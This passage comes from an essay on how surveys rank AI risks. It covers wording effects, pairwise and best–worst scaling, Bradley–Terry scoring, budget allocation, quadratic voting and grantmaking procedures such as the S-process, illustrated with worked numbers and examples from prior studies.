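The wording of a single question can also suggest a partition. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median answer was 15%, close to one in seven. Ding and Feldman (2025, *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*) repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the results, though the effects were weaker.

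Something similar may have happened in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents answered one of the direct extinction questions. They were also asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the direct questions. Respondents may start from 50% when they see only two possibilities, extinction or no extinction, and from a lower figure when they see a longer list. The medians were much closer, at 5% for the list and 5% to 10% for the direct questions, so this explanation would apply mainly to people who gave high estimates.

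Listing the separate paths to an outcome doesn't always make people judge it more likely. When they learn the probability of every path, they may judge the outcome less likely, because each number looks small. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of participants who gave extremely low answers had caused much of this effect.

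### When the order changes

If a new format lowers every answer by the same rule, each respondent still ranks the risks in the same order, but the order of the averages may change. For example, one expert might give risk A a 1% chance and risk B 15%, while another gives them 40% and 15%. Risk A then has the higher average, 20.5% to 15%. If an odds format turns 40% into 8%, 15% into 5% and 1% into almost nothing, each expert still puts the same risk first, but B has the higher average, 5% to about 4%. In a larger panel, medians would largely avoid this problem, because the respondent in the middle for each risk stays in the middle.

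If every risk gets the same treatment, switching between percentages and odds, or between fixed years and fixed probabilities, should mainly affect the overall level of the answers, not the order of the risks. But when a percentage for one risk is compared with odds for another from a different survey, the difference in format can change which risk appears larger. Naming a cause or splitting an entry affects one risk more than the rest, so it can change the order directly. Replacing the list with an open question can also change the order, because some risks come to mind more easily than others.

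Even when every risk is rated on the same scale, the scale can raise the ratings of some risks more than others if experts know less about them. The Delphi study used five levels of harm, so splitting the probability equally among them would put 20% on catastrophe. Suppose the experts believe that a well-understood risk has a 10% chance of catastrophe and a poorly understood one has a 6% chance. If w, the weight on the equal split, is 0.25 for the first risk and 0.5 for the second, their stated chances would be 12.5% and 13%, and the smaller risk would be rated higher.

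Careful questionnaire design may not prevent this. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that anchoring persisted even in carefully designed surveys, and they propose statistical models to correct the answers. A simpler check is to divide the panel into random groups and give each group a list that splits up the same risks differently. If criminal use ranks first as one entry but drops when split into three, or the reverse, its rank depends on how the organisers drew up the list.

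## Asking which of two risks is greater: pairwise and best–worst choices

Someone who rates 24 risks one at a time can call them all serious. A pairwise comparison prevents this by having respondents choose which of two risks, such as deepfakes and data poisoning, will do more harm. With no scale, they can't give both risks the top rating, and acquiescence can't affect the result because there is no statement to agree with.

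The format also removes differences in how people use a scale. Someone who worries about everything and someone who worries about very little may both choose deepfakes, and their answers count equally. In *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling in Marketing*, Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) note that average ratings often differ little when people can call every item important without having to choose between them.

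Respondents can still answer carelessly when they have to choose, for example by always clicking the risk on the left. If the software shuffles the positions, such clicks split evenly between the two risks and pull the result towards 50%. This narrows the gaps between risks but doesn't raise the scores of all of them, as careless ratings can. Suppose 80% of a panel compare two risks properly and three quarters of them choose deepfakes, while the other 20% click at random. Deepfakes then get 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, instead of 75%.

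### How choices become scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to turn such percentages into positions on a scale. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may prefer a different one each time. He supposed that a person's impression of each sample varies around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. If two samples are far apart in quality, the same one wins almost every time. If they are close, the impressions overlap and the choices vary, so the amount of inconsistency shows how close the two items are. His law reads:

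S_A − S_B = z × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the positions of items A and B. The σ terms, which he called discriminal dispersions, measure how much the impressions of each item vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. z is the share of choices that A wins, converted into standard deviations. It is 0 for 50% and about 0.52 for 70%. In the simplest version, Case V, all items have the same dispersion and the impressions are uncorrelated. The distance between A and B is then 1.41 × z, with the dispersion as the unit.

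Most surveys today use a close relative of Case V, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If risk A has score a and risk B has score b, then:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Suppose respondents judge risk A greater than risk B in 70% of comparisons and B greater than C in 60%, which are odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying these gives the odds of A over C, 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5 to 1, so respondents should choose A over C in 3.5 / 4.5, or about 78%, of comparisons. Thurstone's Case V model also predicts 78%. If C's Bradley–Terry score is set at 0, B's is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41, and A's is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25.

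That prediction could easily fail. If each respondent ranks the risks consistently but the rankings differ from person to person, the first two percentages are compatible with A beating C in anywhere from 30% to 100% of choices. A result of 55% would mean that no single set of scores fits the panel. Thurstone developed his law for one person who judges the same pair many times. He thought it was usually safe to apply it to a group whose members each judge once, unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices", as respondents may well be on AI risks.

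### Getting by with fewer questions

A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six items make 15 pairs, but the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate would make 276. A respondent who spent ten seconds on each pair would need 46 minutes to compare them all.

Best–worst scaling gets more comparisons from each question. Respondents see a small set of risks and choose the greatest and the least. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as the greatest and D as the least, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. Those two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

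| Risks in the set | Pairs in the set | Pairs settled by two choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 |

Eighteen sets of four have 72 places, enough to show each of 24 risks three times. In a test with features of fast-food drive-throughs, which Orme (2009) describes in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response* ("MaxDiff" is another name for the method), people took a median of about 23 seconds per set of four. At that speed, eighteen sets would take seven minutes. AI risks need longer definitions than drive-throughs do, and eighteen sets is slightly above the usual range of eight to fifteen that the software company Sawtooth gives in *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*

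The sets also have to be balanced. In a balanced incomplete block design, every item appears equally often, and every pair of items appears together equally often. Louviere and colleagues used this design to ask 420 Sydney residents about six weekend destinations. Ten sets of three showed each destination five times and each pair twice. They warn that if one item appears more often than the rest, respondents may think the survey is really about that item.

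For 24 risks in sets of four, perfect balance takes at least 138 sets. That is far too many for one person, so organisers can give different respondents different sets. If 272 people, the size of the Delphi panel, answered eighteen sets each, every pair of risks would appear together about 106 times.

The simplest way to score the answers is to add a point each time a risk is chosen as greatest and subtract one each time it is chosen as least, so a risk shown three times gets between −3 and +3 from each person. Under the standard model, these totals contain all the information needed to estimate the scores. The model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to larger sets by adding a term to the denominator for each further item. Software can also fit the model directly by searching for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

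One person's counts are crude, because risks in the middle are seldom chosen as greatest or least and many of them score 0. Louviere and colleagues advise caution about drawing conclusions on individuals. Averages across a panel are more informative. In the Sydney survey, average scores accounted for 86% of the variation in how often people said they had visited each destination. This is modest evidence, since the survey covered six destinations and relied on self-reported trips. It also concerns holidays, where people know their own tastes, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of future AI harms.

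A computer can also choose each pair based on earlier answers. Sempere (2022) did this in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* ("EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). His program uses merge sort, a standard method that sorts small groups of items and then merges them. If a respondent has put A above B and B above C, the program doesn't present A and C as a pair. Merge sort needs at most 89 comparisons for 24 risks, about a third of the 276 possible pairs, but the skipped pairs are the ones that could have exposed a mistake.

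### Food safety

Jordan Louviere, a specialist in how people make choices, devised best–worst scaling at the University of Alberta in 1987. In *Best-Worst Scaling*, Louviere, Flynn and Marley recall that when a doctoral student tried the first task and asked how it worked, Louviere told her he did not know.

Louviere and Adam Finn published the first application in 1992. Polls that ask about one issue at a time tend to find high concern about each one, which leaves officials unsure when to act. Finn and Louviere asked people to choose between food safety and other public issues, such as the cost of living and the environment. Food safety mattered little to their sample. According to the book, the result helped prevent an expensive advertising campaign to convince the public that its food was safe.

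This account comes from the method's inventor. The result shows that people cared more about other issues, which is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere. They may still have thought their food was unsafe, because people can be very worried about food and even more worried about rent.

A later study used the method on a list of risks and included experts. In *Investigating heterogeneity in food risk perceptions using Best-Worst Scaling*, Millman, Rigby and Jones (2020) asked 296 people which kitchen habits were most and least likely to give someone food poisoning. About 41% of them had academic knowledge of food safety or had managed it at work. Each person saw nine sets of four habits from a list of fourteen. The scores differed widely, from 19.30 for eating undercooked chicken to 2.35 for defrosting meat or fish at room temperature.

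Respondents disagreed a good deal, which the averages did not show. The researchers sorted them by their patterns of choice and found six groups. Experts were more likely than the public to be in two of these groups and less likely to be in two others.

| Habit | Two groups with more of the public | Two groups with more experts |
|---|---|---|
| Not using antibacterial spray | 9.69 and 9.19 | 1.21 and 2.55 |
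| Using the washing-up cloth on the floor | 14.44 and 7.19 | 1.27 and 2.90 |
| Eating burgers that are pink in the middle | 2.30 and 3.75 | 13.79 and 8.99 |
| Reheating rice left to cool overnight | 4.22 and 1.33 | 2.22 and 15.55 |

On sprays, cloths and burgers, the two expert groups agreed with each other and differed from the public groups. On rice, which can contain a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy, one expert group's score was seven times as high as the other's. Comparing the average expert with the average member of the public would have missed this split. Best–worst averages can hide such splits, just as average ratings can, but the individual choices contain enough detail to reveal them.

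Millman and colleagues recruited participants by asking contacts to forward an email, so we can infer little about the wider population from the sizes of the groups. They also had no figures on actual illness to check the scores against. The study is good evidence that forced choices can separate the risks on a list and reveal different priorities, but it doesn't show that the resulting order is correct.

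### A public vote on AI

Few studies have applied these methods to AI risk, and none seems to have used best–worst choices yet. The closest example is a pairwise vote in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about what it would take to make AI safe. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44, including the five that ranked highest.

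Each statement's score rose with the share of comparisons it won. The highest score was 67, for a statement that people should understand AI fully and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The lowest was 20, for letting AI "run wild" without regulation. The vote clearly separated popular statements from unpopular ones, but it did little to separate the top five, which all scored between 63 and 67.

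The statements also mixed risks with remedies. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk, because statements on oversight, understanding and governance scored highest on average. But someone who prefers oversight to preventing misinformation may expect oversight to reduce misinformation along with other harms. A cleaner test would have kept risks and remedies in separate comparisons.

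Wording can also affect the results of a forced choice. A statement about AI being "used to spread misinformation" came eighth, while one about its being "used for disinformation" came 35th. Unlike misinformation, disinformation is always deliberate, but few voters can have meant to rank the two so far apart.

### Ties, coin tosses and circles

Respondents who see no difference between two risks still have to pick one. If they choose at random, their picks roughly cancel out. With 272 respondents and no real preference, each risk's share would fall between 44% and 56% in about 95% of surveys. Undecided respondents distort the result more if they share a habit, such as picking the risk they have heard more about. The more famous risk might then get 60% of the choices, which would look like a real lead.

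Thurstone's method did not allow "equal" answers, but later versions of the Bradley–Terry model do, so organisers can offer "about the same" as an option. This again lets respondents in a hurry avoid deciding which risk is greater.

Asking some pairs twice, with the positions swapped and other questions in between, helps more because it separates guessing from disagreement. Suppose two risks split a panel 50 to 50. If everyone is guessing, about half of the respondents will choose the same risk again, whereas nearly all of them will if the panel consists of two groups with firm views.

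A respondent's choices can also be circular. Someone may put fraud above engineered viruses because fraud is more likely, engineered viruses above deepfakes because they could kill more people, and deepfakes above fraud because they were in the news that morning. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three risks, so an analyst can compare each person's rate with that figure. Sempere's program prevents circles by never asking the question that would complete one, so it produces a consistent order even for respondents whose answers would have contradicted it.

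A panel's majority can judge risk A greater than B, B greater than C, and C greater than A, even when each member is consistent. In this invented example, three equal-sized groups of experts rank three risks.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons | Fraud | Job losses |
| 2 | Fraud | Job losses | Weapons |
| 3 | Job losses | Weapons | Fraud |

Two thirds of the panel put weapons above fraud, two thirds put fraud above job losses, and two thirds put job losses above weapons. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three risks the same score, although every expert has a clear order of priority. Average ratings would also come out alike, but with pairwise choices the problem can be detected, because equal scores predict a 50% split for every pair and the actual majorities are 67%. Readers can't see this mismatch if organisers publish only the scores.

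### Every list has a leader

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether the risks on a list are serious, because one risk will rank highest whether all of them are trivial or all are catastrophic.

Anchored scaling tries to fix this by also asking respondents, after each set of four items, whether all, only some, or none of them are important. Analysts treat the border between important and unimportant as an extra item and estimate its score along with the others.

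Orme, who works for Sawtooth, tested the idea on 24 features of drive-throughs. A first group of respondents chose among all 24. He then split the list into the twelve strongest and the twelve weakest and showed each half to different people. With an anchor, all twelve strong features scored above all twelve weak ones, a difference that could not have been detected from the choices alone. The combined scores also closely matched the first group's (R² of 0.95 when respondents had first named important features in their own words, and 0.94 when they hadn't). The extra question took about three seconds per set.

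The anchor brings back some of the problems that forced choices avoid. People differ in what they call important, as Orme acknowledges, and those who tend to agree can answer "all four" every time. Even for drive-throughs, respondents who saw the strong features called all four important in 44% of sets. Specialists judging AI risks might do so almost always, and the anchor would then show only that every risk is above a low threshold.

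Incidents of known size, like those in anchoring vignettes, might work better as anchors. Organisers could add several to the list and estimate the size of each risk from which incidents respondents judge to be smaller.

### Greater in what respect?

People asked which of two risks is greater can still interpret "greater" differently. Erdem and Rigby (2010), in *Using Best Worst Scaling to Investigate Perceptions of Control & Concern*, gave 270 English farmers and consumers the same list of 20 risks. Some chose the risks that worried them most and least, and others chose those over which they had most and least control. Climate change ranked eighth for worry and seventeenth for control. Each group was told which criterion to use, but if a survey asks which risk is more "pressing", each respondent can combine worry, control, likelihood and severity in their own way.

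Numbers don't always make a criterion clear either. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked people with experience in AI alignment to value various goods, including an improvement of 5 percentage points in US AI policy, relative to training one more technical researcher. A reader thought it absurd that respondents had valued the policy improvement about as highly as 32.5 good video explainers. Another thought the videos might well achieve more than 5%, since the government's competence on the subject was close to zero. Even a commenter who quoted the survey's definition of the improvement called that definition poor.

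A clearer question would be which of two AI risks will cause more deaths worldwide in the next five years. It would leave out financial losses and harm to privacy and democracy, so organisers who care about those would have to ask about them separately and decide how to weigh the answers.

### Consistency is not size

The most serious limitation for anyone setting a budget is that the scores measure how reliably people choose one risk over another, not how much greater they think it is. If everyone on a panel believes that risk A will do more harm than risk B, A gets 100% of the choices, whether they think it will do 10% more harm or a thousand times more.

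Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates part of this problem with three handwriting samples, A, B and C. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Judges' impressions vary more for B than for A, and most for C, so it takes a larger gap between B and C to produce the same 71%. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two gaps as equal. Future AI risks are presumably harder to judge than familiar ones, so their real lead over those risks could be larger than their scores suggest.

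Careless answers also shrink the differences between scores. If 90% of a careful panel choose A over B, the scores of A and B differ by 2.2. If half of that panel instead clicked at random, A would win 70% of the choices and the scores would differ by 0.85. Orme found signs of this in his test, where people who judged the weak features answered less consistently, which probably compressed their scores. The gap between two risks may therefore be smaller in one survey than in another only because respondents answered less carefully.

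Ratios between best–worst scores need careful interpretation. Millman and colleagues convert their scores so that a habit with twice the score counts as twice as risky, and conclude that undercooked chicken is at least six times as likely to make someone ill as the least risky habits. But their formula gives the chance that a habit would be picked as riskiest from a set with three average ones. That chance is 25% for an average habit and can't exceed 100%, so even an extremely dangerous habit can't score more than four times as high as an average one. On a list of AI risks, where expected losses might differ a thousandfold, such scores could badly understate how far the largest risk exceeds the others.

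### Asking how many times greater

Respondents can give the size of a difference directly if they are asked how many times greater one item is than another, as they are in Sempere's program. In his first experiment, six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing the value of 15 pieces of writing, from a comment on an online forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory.

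The researchers ranked the items in fairly similar orders, which is not surprising for such a varied list, but their ratios differed widely. One researcher's values spanned about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, and another's spanned more than twelve. Individuals' answers were also inconsistent. One participant valued item M at twice item L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J. These ratios make M worth 400 times J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Sempere combines such conflicting estimates with a geometric mean, which here would be about 115, but that single number doesn't show that the two estimates differed twelvefold.

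His second experiment is more relevant to AI safety, though it valued grants and not risks. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers how much good a set of past grants had done. Most of them both compared pairs of grants and compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, then linked the reference grants to a common unit, a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The participants gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value. In many cases, a person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap.

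After an hour's discussion, the researchers' final estimates mostly agreed. Sempere treats this as a weak sign of accuracy, because people may converge by learning from each other or by giving in to the group. The test of agreement was also lenient, since one researcher's range for a grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other estimate.

Still, many of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant, and one gave the leading grant 71% of it. Inconsistent ratios may therefore be enough to show that a few items matter far more than the rest, even if they can't establish the exact proportions. For the final estimates, Sempere had replaced the comparisons with a simpler task in which participants divided about 100 units of value among the grants. Some of them found this more convenient and less painful than comparing pairs.

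## Asking people to divide a budget

Sempere's researchers used constant-sum allocation when they divided about 100 units of value among past grants. In this method, each respondent divides a fixed total, such as 100 points or an imaginary $10 million, among all the items on a list. Anyone who wants to give deepfakes ten more points has to take ten points from something else, so respondents can't rate every risk as serious. The method also records how large the difference between two risks is. A respondent can give deepfakes 60 points and data poisoning 5, whereas a pairwise comparison would record only that the respondent chose deepfakes.

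The meaning of the points depends on the instructions. If respondents divide them by how much harm they expect each risk to cause, they are judging severity in another format. If they divide money for reducing the risks, they also have to consider what the money could achieve and who else is already paying, so the largest risk may not get the most money.

### What a budget reveals about importance

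Suppose that spending x_j on risk j brings a benefit of w_j × ln(x_j), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of spending on a given risk then adds the same benefit, which is proportional to the weight w_j. The task is to divide a budget of B among the risks to maximize the total benefit.

One more dollar for risk j adds w_j / x_j. At the best allocation, this marginal value is the same for every risk. If its common value is λ, then x_j = w_j / λ, and because the amounts add up to B, λ = Σw / B. This gives:

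x_j = B × w_j / Σw

With weights of 6, 3 and 1 and a budget of $10 million, the three risks get $6 million, $3 million and $1 million. Spending is proportional to the weights only because of the logarithm. If returns are linear, the benefit is w_j × x_j, and a dollar spent on the first risk always does more good than a dollar spent on either of the others, so the whole budget should go to the first risk, even if the second risk's weight were 5.9.

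| Assumption about returns | Risk A (weight 6) | Risk B (weight 3) | Risk C (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit is w × x (linear) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Benefit is w × √x | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Benefit is w × ln(x) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Remaining harm is w / x | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Analysts who see only the allocation have to infer the weight a respondent gives each risk, and their results can vary widely with the assumption they use. Suppose a respondent allocates 60, 30 and 10 to risks A, B and C. Risk A has six times the weight of risk C on the logarithmic assumption, 2.4 times on the square-root assumption, and 36 times on the assumption in the last row. A nearly even budget can also come from someone who thinks one risk is much worse than the rest but expects extra money to become less useful quickly.

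Organisers can state the returns to spending in the instructions, for example by telling respondents to assume that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Organisers can also treat the allocation as advice on spending rather than as a measure of importance. That advice is only as good as the respondents' forecasts of what each safeguard would achieve.

### The whole budget and the next dollar

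A respondent who divides an entire budget says how much each risk should get in total. Most funders control only part of the money and must decide where to add to what others spend. In this example, returns are logarithmic, others already spend $9.5 million, and a new funder has $2.5 million.

| Risk | Weight | Others already spend | Best total if all $12 million were free to move | Value of a further dollar now (w / x) | New funder should add |
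|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $8 million | $7.2 million | 0.75 | $0 |
| B | 3 | $1 million | $3.6 million | 3 | $2 million |
| C | 1 | $0.5 million | $1.2 million | 2 | $0.5 million |

Risk A deserves the largest total but none of the new money. Respondents with the same beliefs would therefore rank A above C if asked "How would you divide $12 million?" and C above A if asked "Where should the next $2.5 million go?" If they aren't told which question to answer, some may answer the first and others the second.

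The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, built the S-process (short for "Simulation Process") around the value of the next dollar. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve recommenders gave each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. They adjusted their curves after discussing the applications. Tallinn set similar curves for how far he wanted to rely on each recommender, and made some final adjustments to the amounts.

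An example with two invented organisations, A and B, shows how such curves determine grants. A recommender values the first dollar to A at 10 and thinks the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $1 million. For B, the value starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. If there is $600,000 to give, the first $400,000 goes to A, at which point the next dollar to either organisation is worth 6. The remaining $200,000 is split to keep the two values equal, so A ends up with $550,000 and B with $50,000, and a further dollar to either would be worth 4.5.

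In an earlier round, recommenders drew each curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent in between. This gave applicants a reason to ask for a lot. If the second organisation convinces the recommender that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, its curve falls more slowly and its grant rises from $50,000 to $80,000, even though its first dollar does no more good.

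The 2025 recommenders disagreed sharply about where money would help. Of their three panels, the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, while the Main Track recommended $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. A simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves also recommended nothing. These zeros may not reflect a low opinion of the institute, because each grant reduces the value of the next dollar for everyone. In the earlier round, the software had recommenders take turns placing $1,000 wherever it seemed most valuable, so one enthusiast could meet an organization's funding needs before the others had any reason to contribute.

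The fund also worked out where additional money would go. In the main round, the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about AI, received a recommendation of $2,035,000 and the evaluation group METR one of $548,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), if there were another $5 million, METR would get $220,000 more and the AI Futures Project only $20,000 more. A donor who divided new money in the same proportions as the main round would therefore have favoured the AI Futures Project, contrary to the recommenders' judgement.

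*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. These totals are weak evidence of how the recommenders would rate the underlying risks, because the ratio of almost twelve to one also depends on who applied, how much they could use, and what other donors were paying for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still uses the procedure and planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million through it in 2026. Survey organisers could borrow the procedure's central question, but they would need respondents willing to study every option and draw a curve for it.

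### Votes that cost more and more

Quadratic voting is a simpler way to build diminishing returns into the task. Respondents receive a budget of credits and buy votes for the items on a list. Buying v votes for one item costs v² credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a respondent can cast ten votes for one risk or five for each of four risks.

If every vote for an item is worth the same to a respondent, and u_j is how much a vote for item j is worth, the best number of votes is:

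v_j = u_j × √(B / Σu²)

Respondents therefore cast votes in proportion to how much they care. For values of 6, 3 and 1 and a budget of 100 credits, the formula gives 8.8, 4.4 and 1.5 votes. In whole numbers, this becomes nine, four and one, which uses 98 credits. The fractional votes split the credits about 78, 20 and 2, just like the budget with square-root returns, because the rule for converting credits into votes creates the same kind of falling returns. Analysts know this rule, so they don't have to guess what returns each respondent had in mind.

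*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared the method with ratings on ten US policy proposals, such as a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. The study randomly assigned members of an online panel to rate the proposals on a seven-point scale, to divide 100 credits among votes for or against them, or to do both. About 1,050 to 1,100 people completed each version. The voting-only group took 132 seconds on average, compared with 102 for the ratings-only group, and made about five revisions instead of one.

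Among people who did both tasks, 13.1% gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight of the ten proposals, while 7.2% cast three or more votes on each of at least eight. The budget did not force this difference, since three votes on all ten proposals would use only 90 credits. Votes also separated people who had given the same rating. Among those who gave a proposal the strongest positive rating, 42.3% asked for information on how to take action. The share was almost the same (42.8%) among those who cast three or more votes in favour, but it was lower for those who cast exactly three and higher for those who cast four or more.

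Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, used a harder test than asking for information, which costs respondents nothing. They measured the opinions of 3,551 Americans on ten policies using ratings, ratings plus a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents could then give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them also had the chance to write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

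Votes predicted donations significantly better than ratings did. In the later tasks, the estimated link with behaviour was at least twice as strong for votes as for ratings, though the samples were smaller and the estimates less precise. The importance question strengthened the link by at most half, and none of its gains was statistically significant. But 6% of respondents dropped out of quadratic voting, compared with 1% for the other methods, and its measurements contained more noise as well as more information.

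This evidence is encouraging but indirect for a list of AI risks. Both experiments, like the tests of agree/disagree questions, measured how well a method separates people rather than the items on a list. They also dealt with people's own opinions rather than estimates of future harm.

The budget and the rising price may both be necessary. In preliminary results from the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), neither a fixed budget in which every vote cost the same nor quadratic prices without a budget captured preferences significantly better than Likert ratings. Medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. If the result for equally priced votes holds up, an ordinary constant-sum question could lose much of the advantage that quadratic voting showed in the other two experiments.

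Quadratic voting also has a problem with leftover credits. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed surprisingly few zeros in the votes and suspect that people spent their last credits on issues they felt neutral about. On a risk survey, this would give the least important risks a few extra votes and bring their scores slightly closer to the rest.

### Long lists, even splits and favourite causes

Orme, whose company sells software for best–worst scaling, writes that respondents struggle to divide 100 points among more than about ten items. He showed 350 people the populations of nine European countries, then asked them to judge those populations. Each person rated the countries from 1 to 10, divided 100 points among them and made best–worst choices, in random order.

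The average points put the countries in nearly the right order and separated them more than the ratings did. Individual answers were less reliable. Orme checked whether each person's scores placed the three largest countries above the middle three, and the middle three above the smallest three. The points passed this test for 62% of respondents, the ratings for 65% and the best–worst choices for 72% to 80%, depending on the statistical method. The company behind the test sells one of the methods, so it has an interest in the result, but unlike most such comparisons, the test had correct answers to check against. Scoring 24 AI risks would be much harder than scoring nine countries whose populations respondents had just seen.

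A tired or uncertain respondent can give every item the same amount. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 2001 that some American employees saved for retirement this way, dividing their contributions evenly among whatever funds their plan offered. Employees in plans with more stock funds therefore tended to put more of their money in stocks. In a survey, the same habit would give more points in total to any AI risk that the organisers had split into several entries. To check whether an even split reflects a real opinion, organisers could ask where another 20 points should go, since people who see a difference between the risks should have a ready answer.

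Averages can be nearly equal even when individuals divide the budget unevenly. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 invited in August 2020. Assuming that an existential catastrophe from AI had occurred, they gave a probability to each of five scenarios for how it came about, and to "other scenarios". The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

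If answers added up to 100%, an even split over the six entries would put 16.7% on each. But 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, so at most 4% can have split their answers evenly. The medians were close mainly because respondents disagreed with each other, as individual answers varied widely. Clarke and colleagues warn that the scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive, so some answers may have added up to more than 100%. The survey is also more than six years old and no longer a guide to what researchers believe.

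Respondents may also favour their own field, especially if they expect the results to influence funding. This is easier with points than with ratings. Suppose 50 experts divide 100 points among 24 risks, and 49 of them split evenly, giving each risk 4.2 points. If the last expert puts all 100 on her own specialty, its average rises by 46%, to 6.1. On a five-point scale, an expert who changed a 3 to a 5 would raise the average by 0.04 points. Quadratic voting reduces the effect of favouring one risk. If 49 experts cast two votes for each risk, and the last uses all 100 credits to cast ten votes for one, that risk's average rises by 8%.

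A single enthusiast would also have little effect on medians, but medians generally don't add up to the budget. Grantmakers can instead restrict what each voter may fund. In the earlier S-process round, recommenders declared conflicts of interest and could not fund the organisations involved. A survey can't simply exclude everyone who works on a risk, because those people know the most about it. Organisers could calculate each risk's share with and without its specialists and publish both.

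### What people fund and what worries them

Some surveys have asked people in AI safety to rate factors that would inform a budget. *Expert Survey* asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research on importance and on tractability (how feasible progress is). Ratings suit a list this long, because dividing 100 points among 105 areas would leave an average of less than one point each. Rating the two factors separately also shows whether an area scored low because experts think it matters little or because they think progress is unlikely. A funder would still have to find out how much funding each area already receives.

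*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* came closer to a budget because the answers implied prices. For example, respondents valued the improvement in US AI policy that they had weighed against video explainers about as much as an extra $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. Such prices at least make disagreements visible. Two people who both rate AI policy "very important" might otherwise never discover that one would pay a hundred times more for it than the other.

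Organisations' decisions about protection can be quite different from their stated concerns. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarises a survey in which Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals how their organisations secure AI. The organisations relied most often on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. They relied least often on products made specifically for AI security, which ranked behind features from AI and cloud providers and controls the organisations had built themselves.

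Respondents most often worried about the data flowing through AI agents as they work and the credentials agents use to access other systems. Yet both were among the three types of AI asset least likely to have dedicated controls. AI-generated code was the most common asset, but almost nobody named it as their greatest worry. Fewer than half of the organisations with AI-generated code had a dedicated control for it.

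This gap doesn't show that security teams are spending badly. People may worry most about agents because the protection is weak, and least about code because their existing tools check it. In that case, worry measures the risk that remains after spending, and should be highest where organisations haven't yet spent money. Organisations may also have been slow to respond. Where organisations had not decided who was accountable for AI security, respondents were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as respondents whose chief information security officer was accountable.

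Counting controls is also a poor substitute for measuring spending, since a free setting and a million-dollar system each count as one control. Survey organisers would get a better comparison by asking the same security chiefs how much they spend on each risk now and where they would put the next $100,000. A year later, the organisers could check the answers against the actual budgets.

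## Asking for forecasts that can be scored

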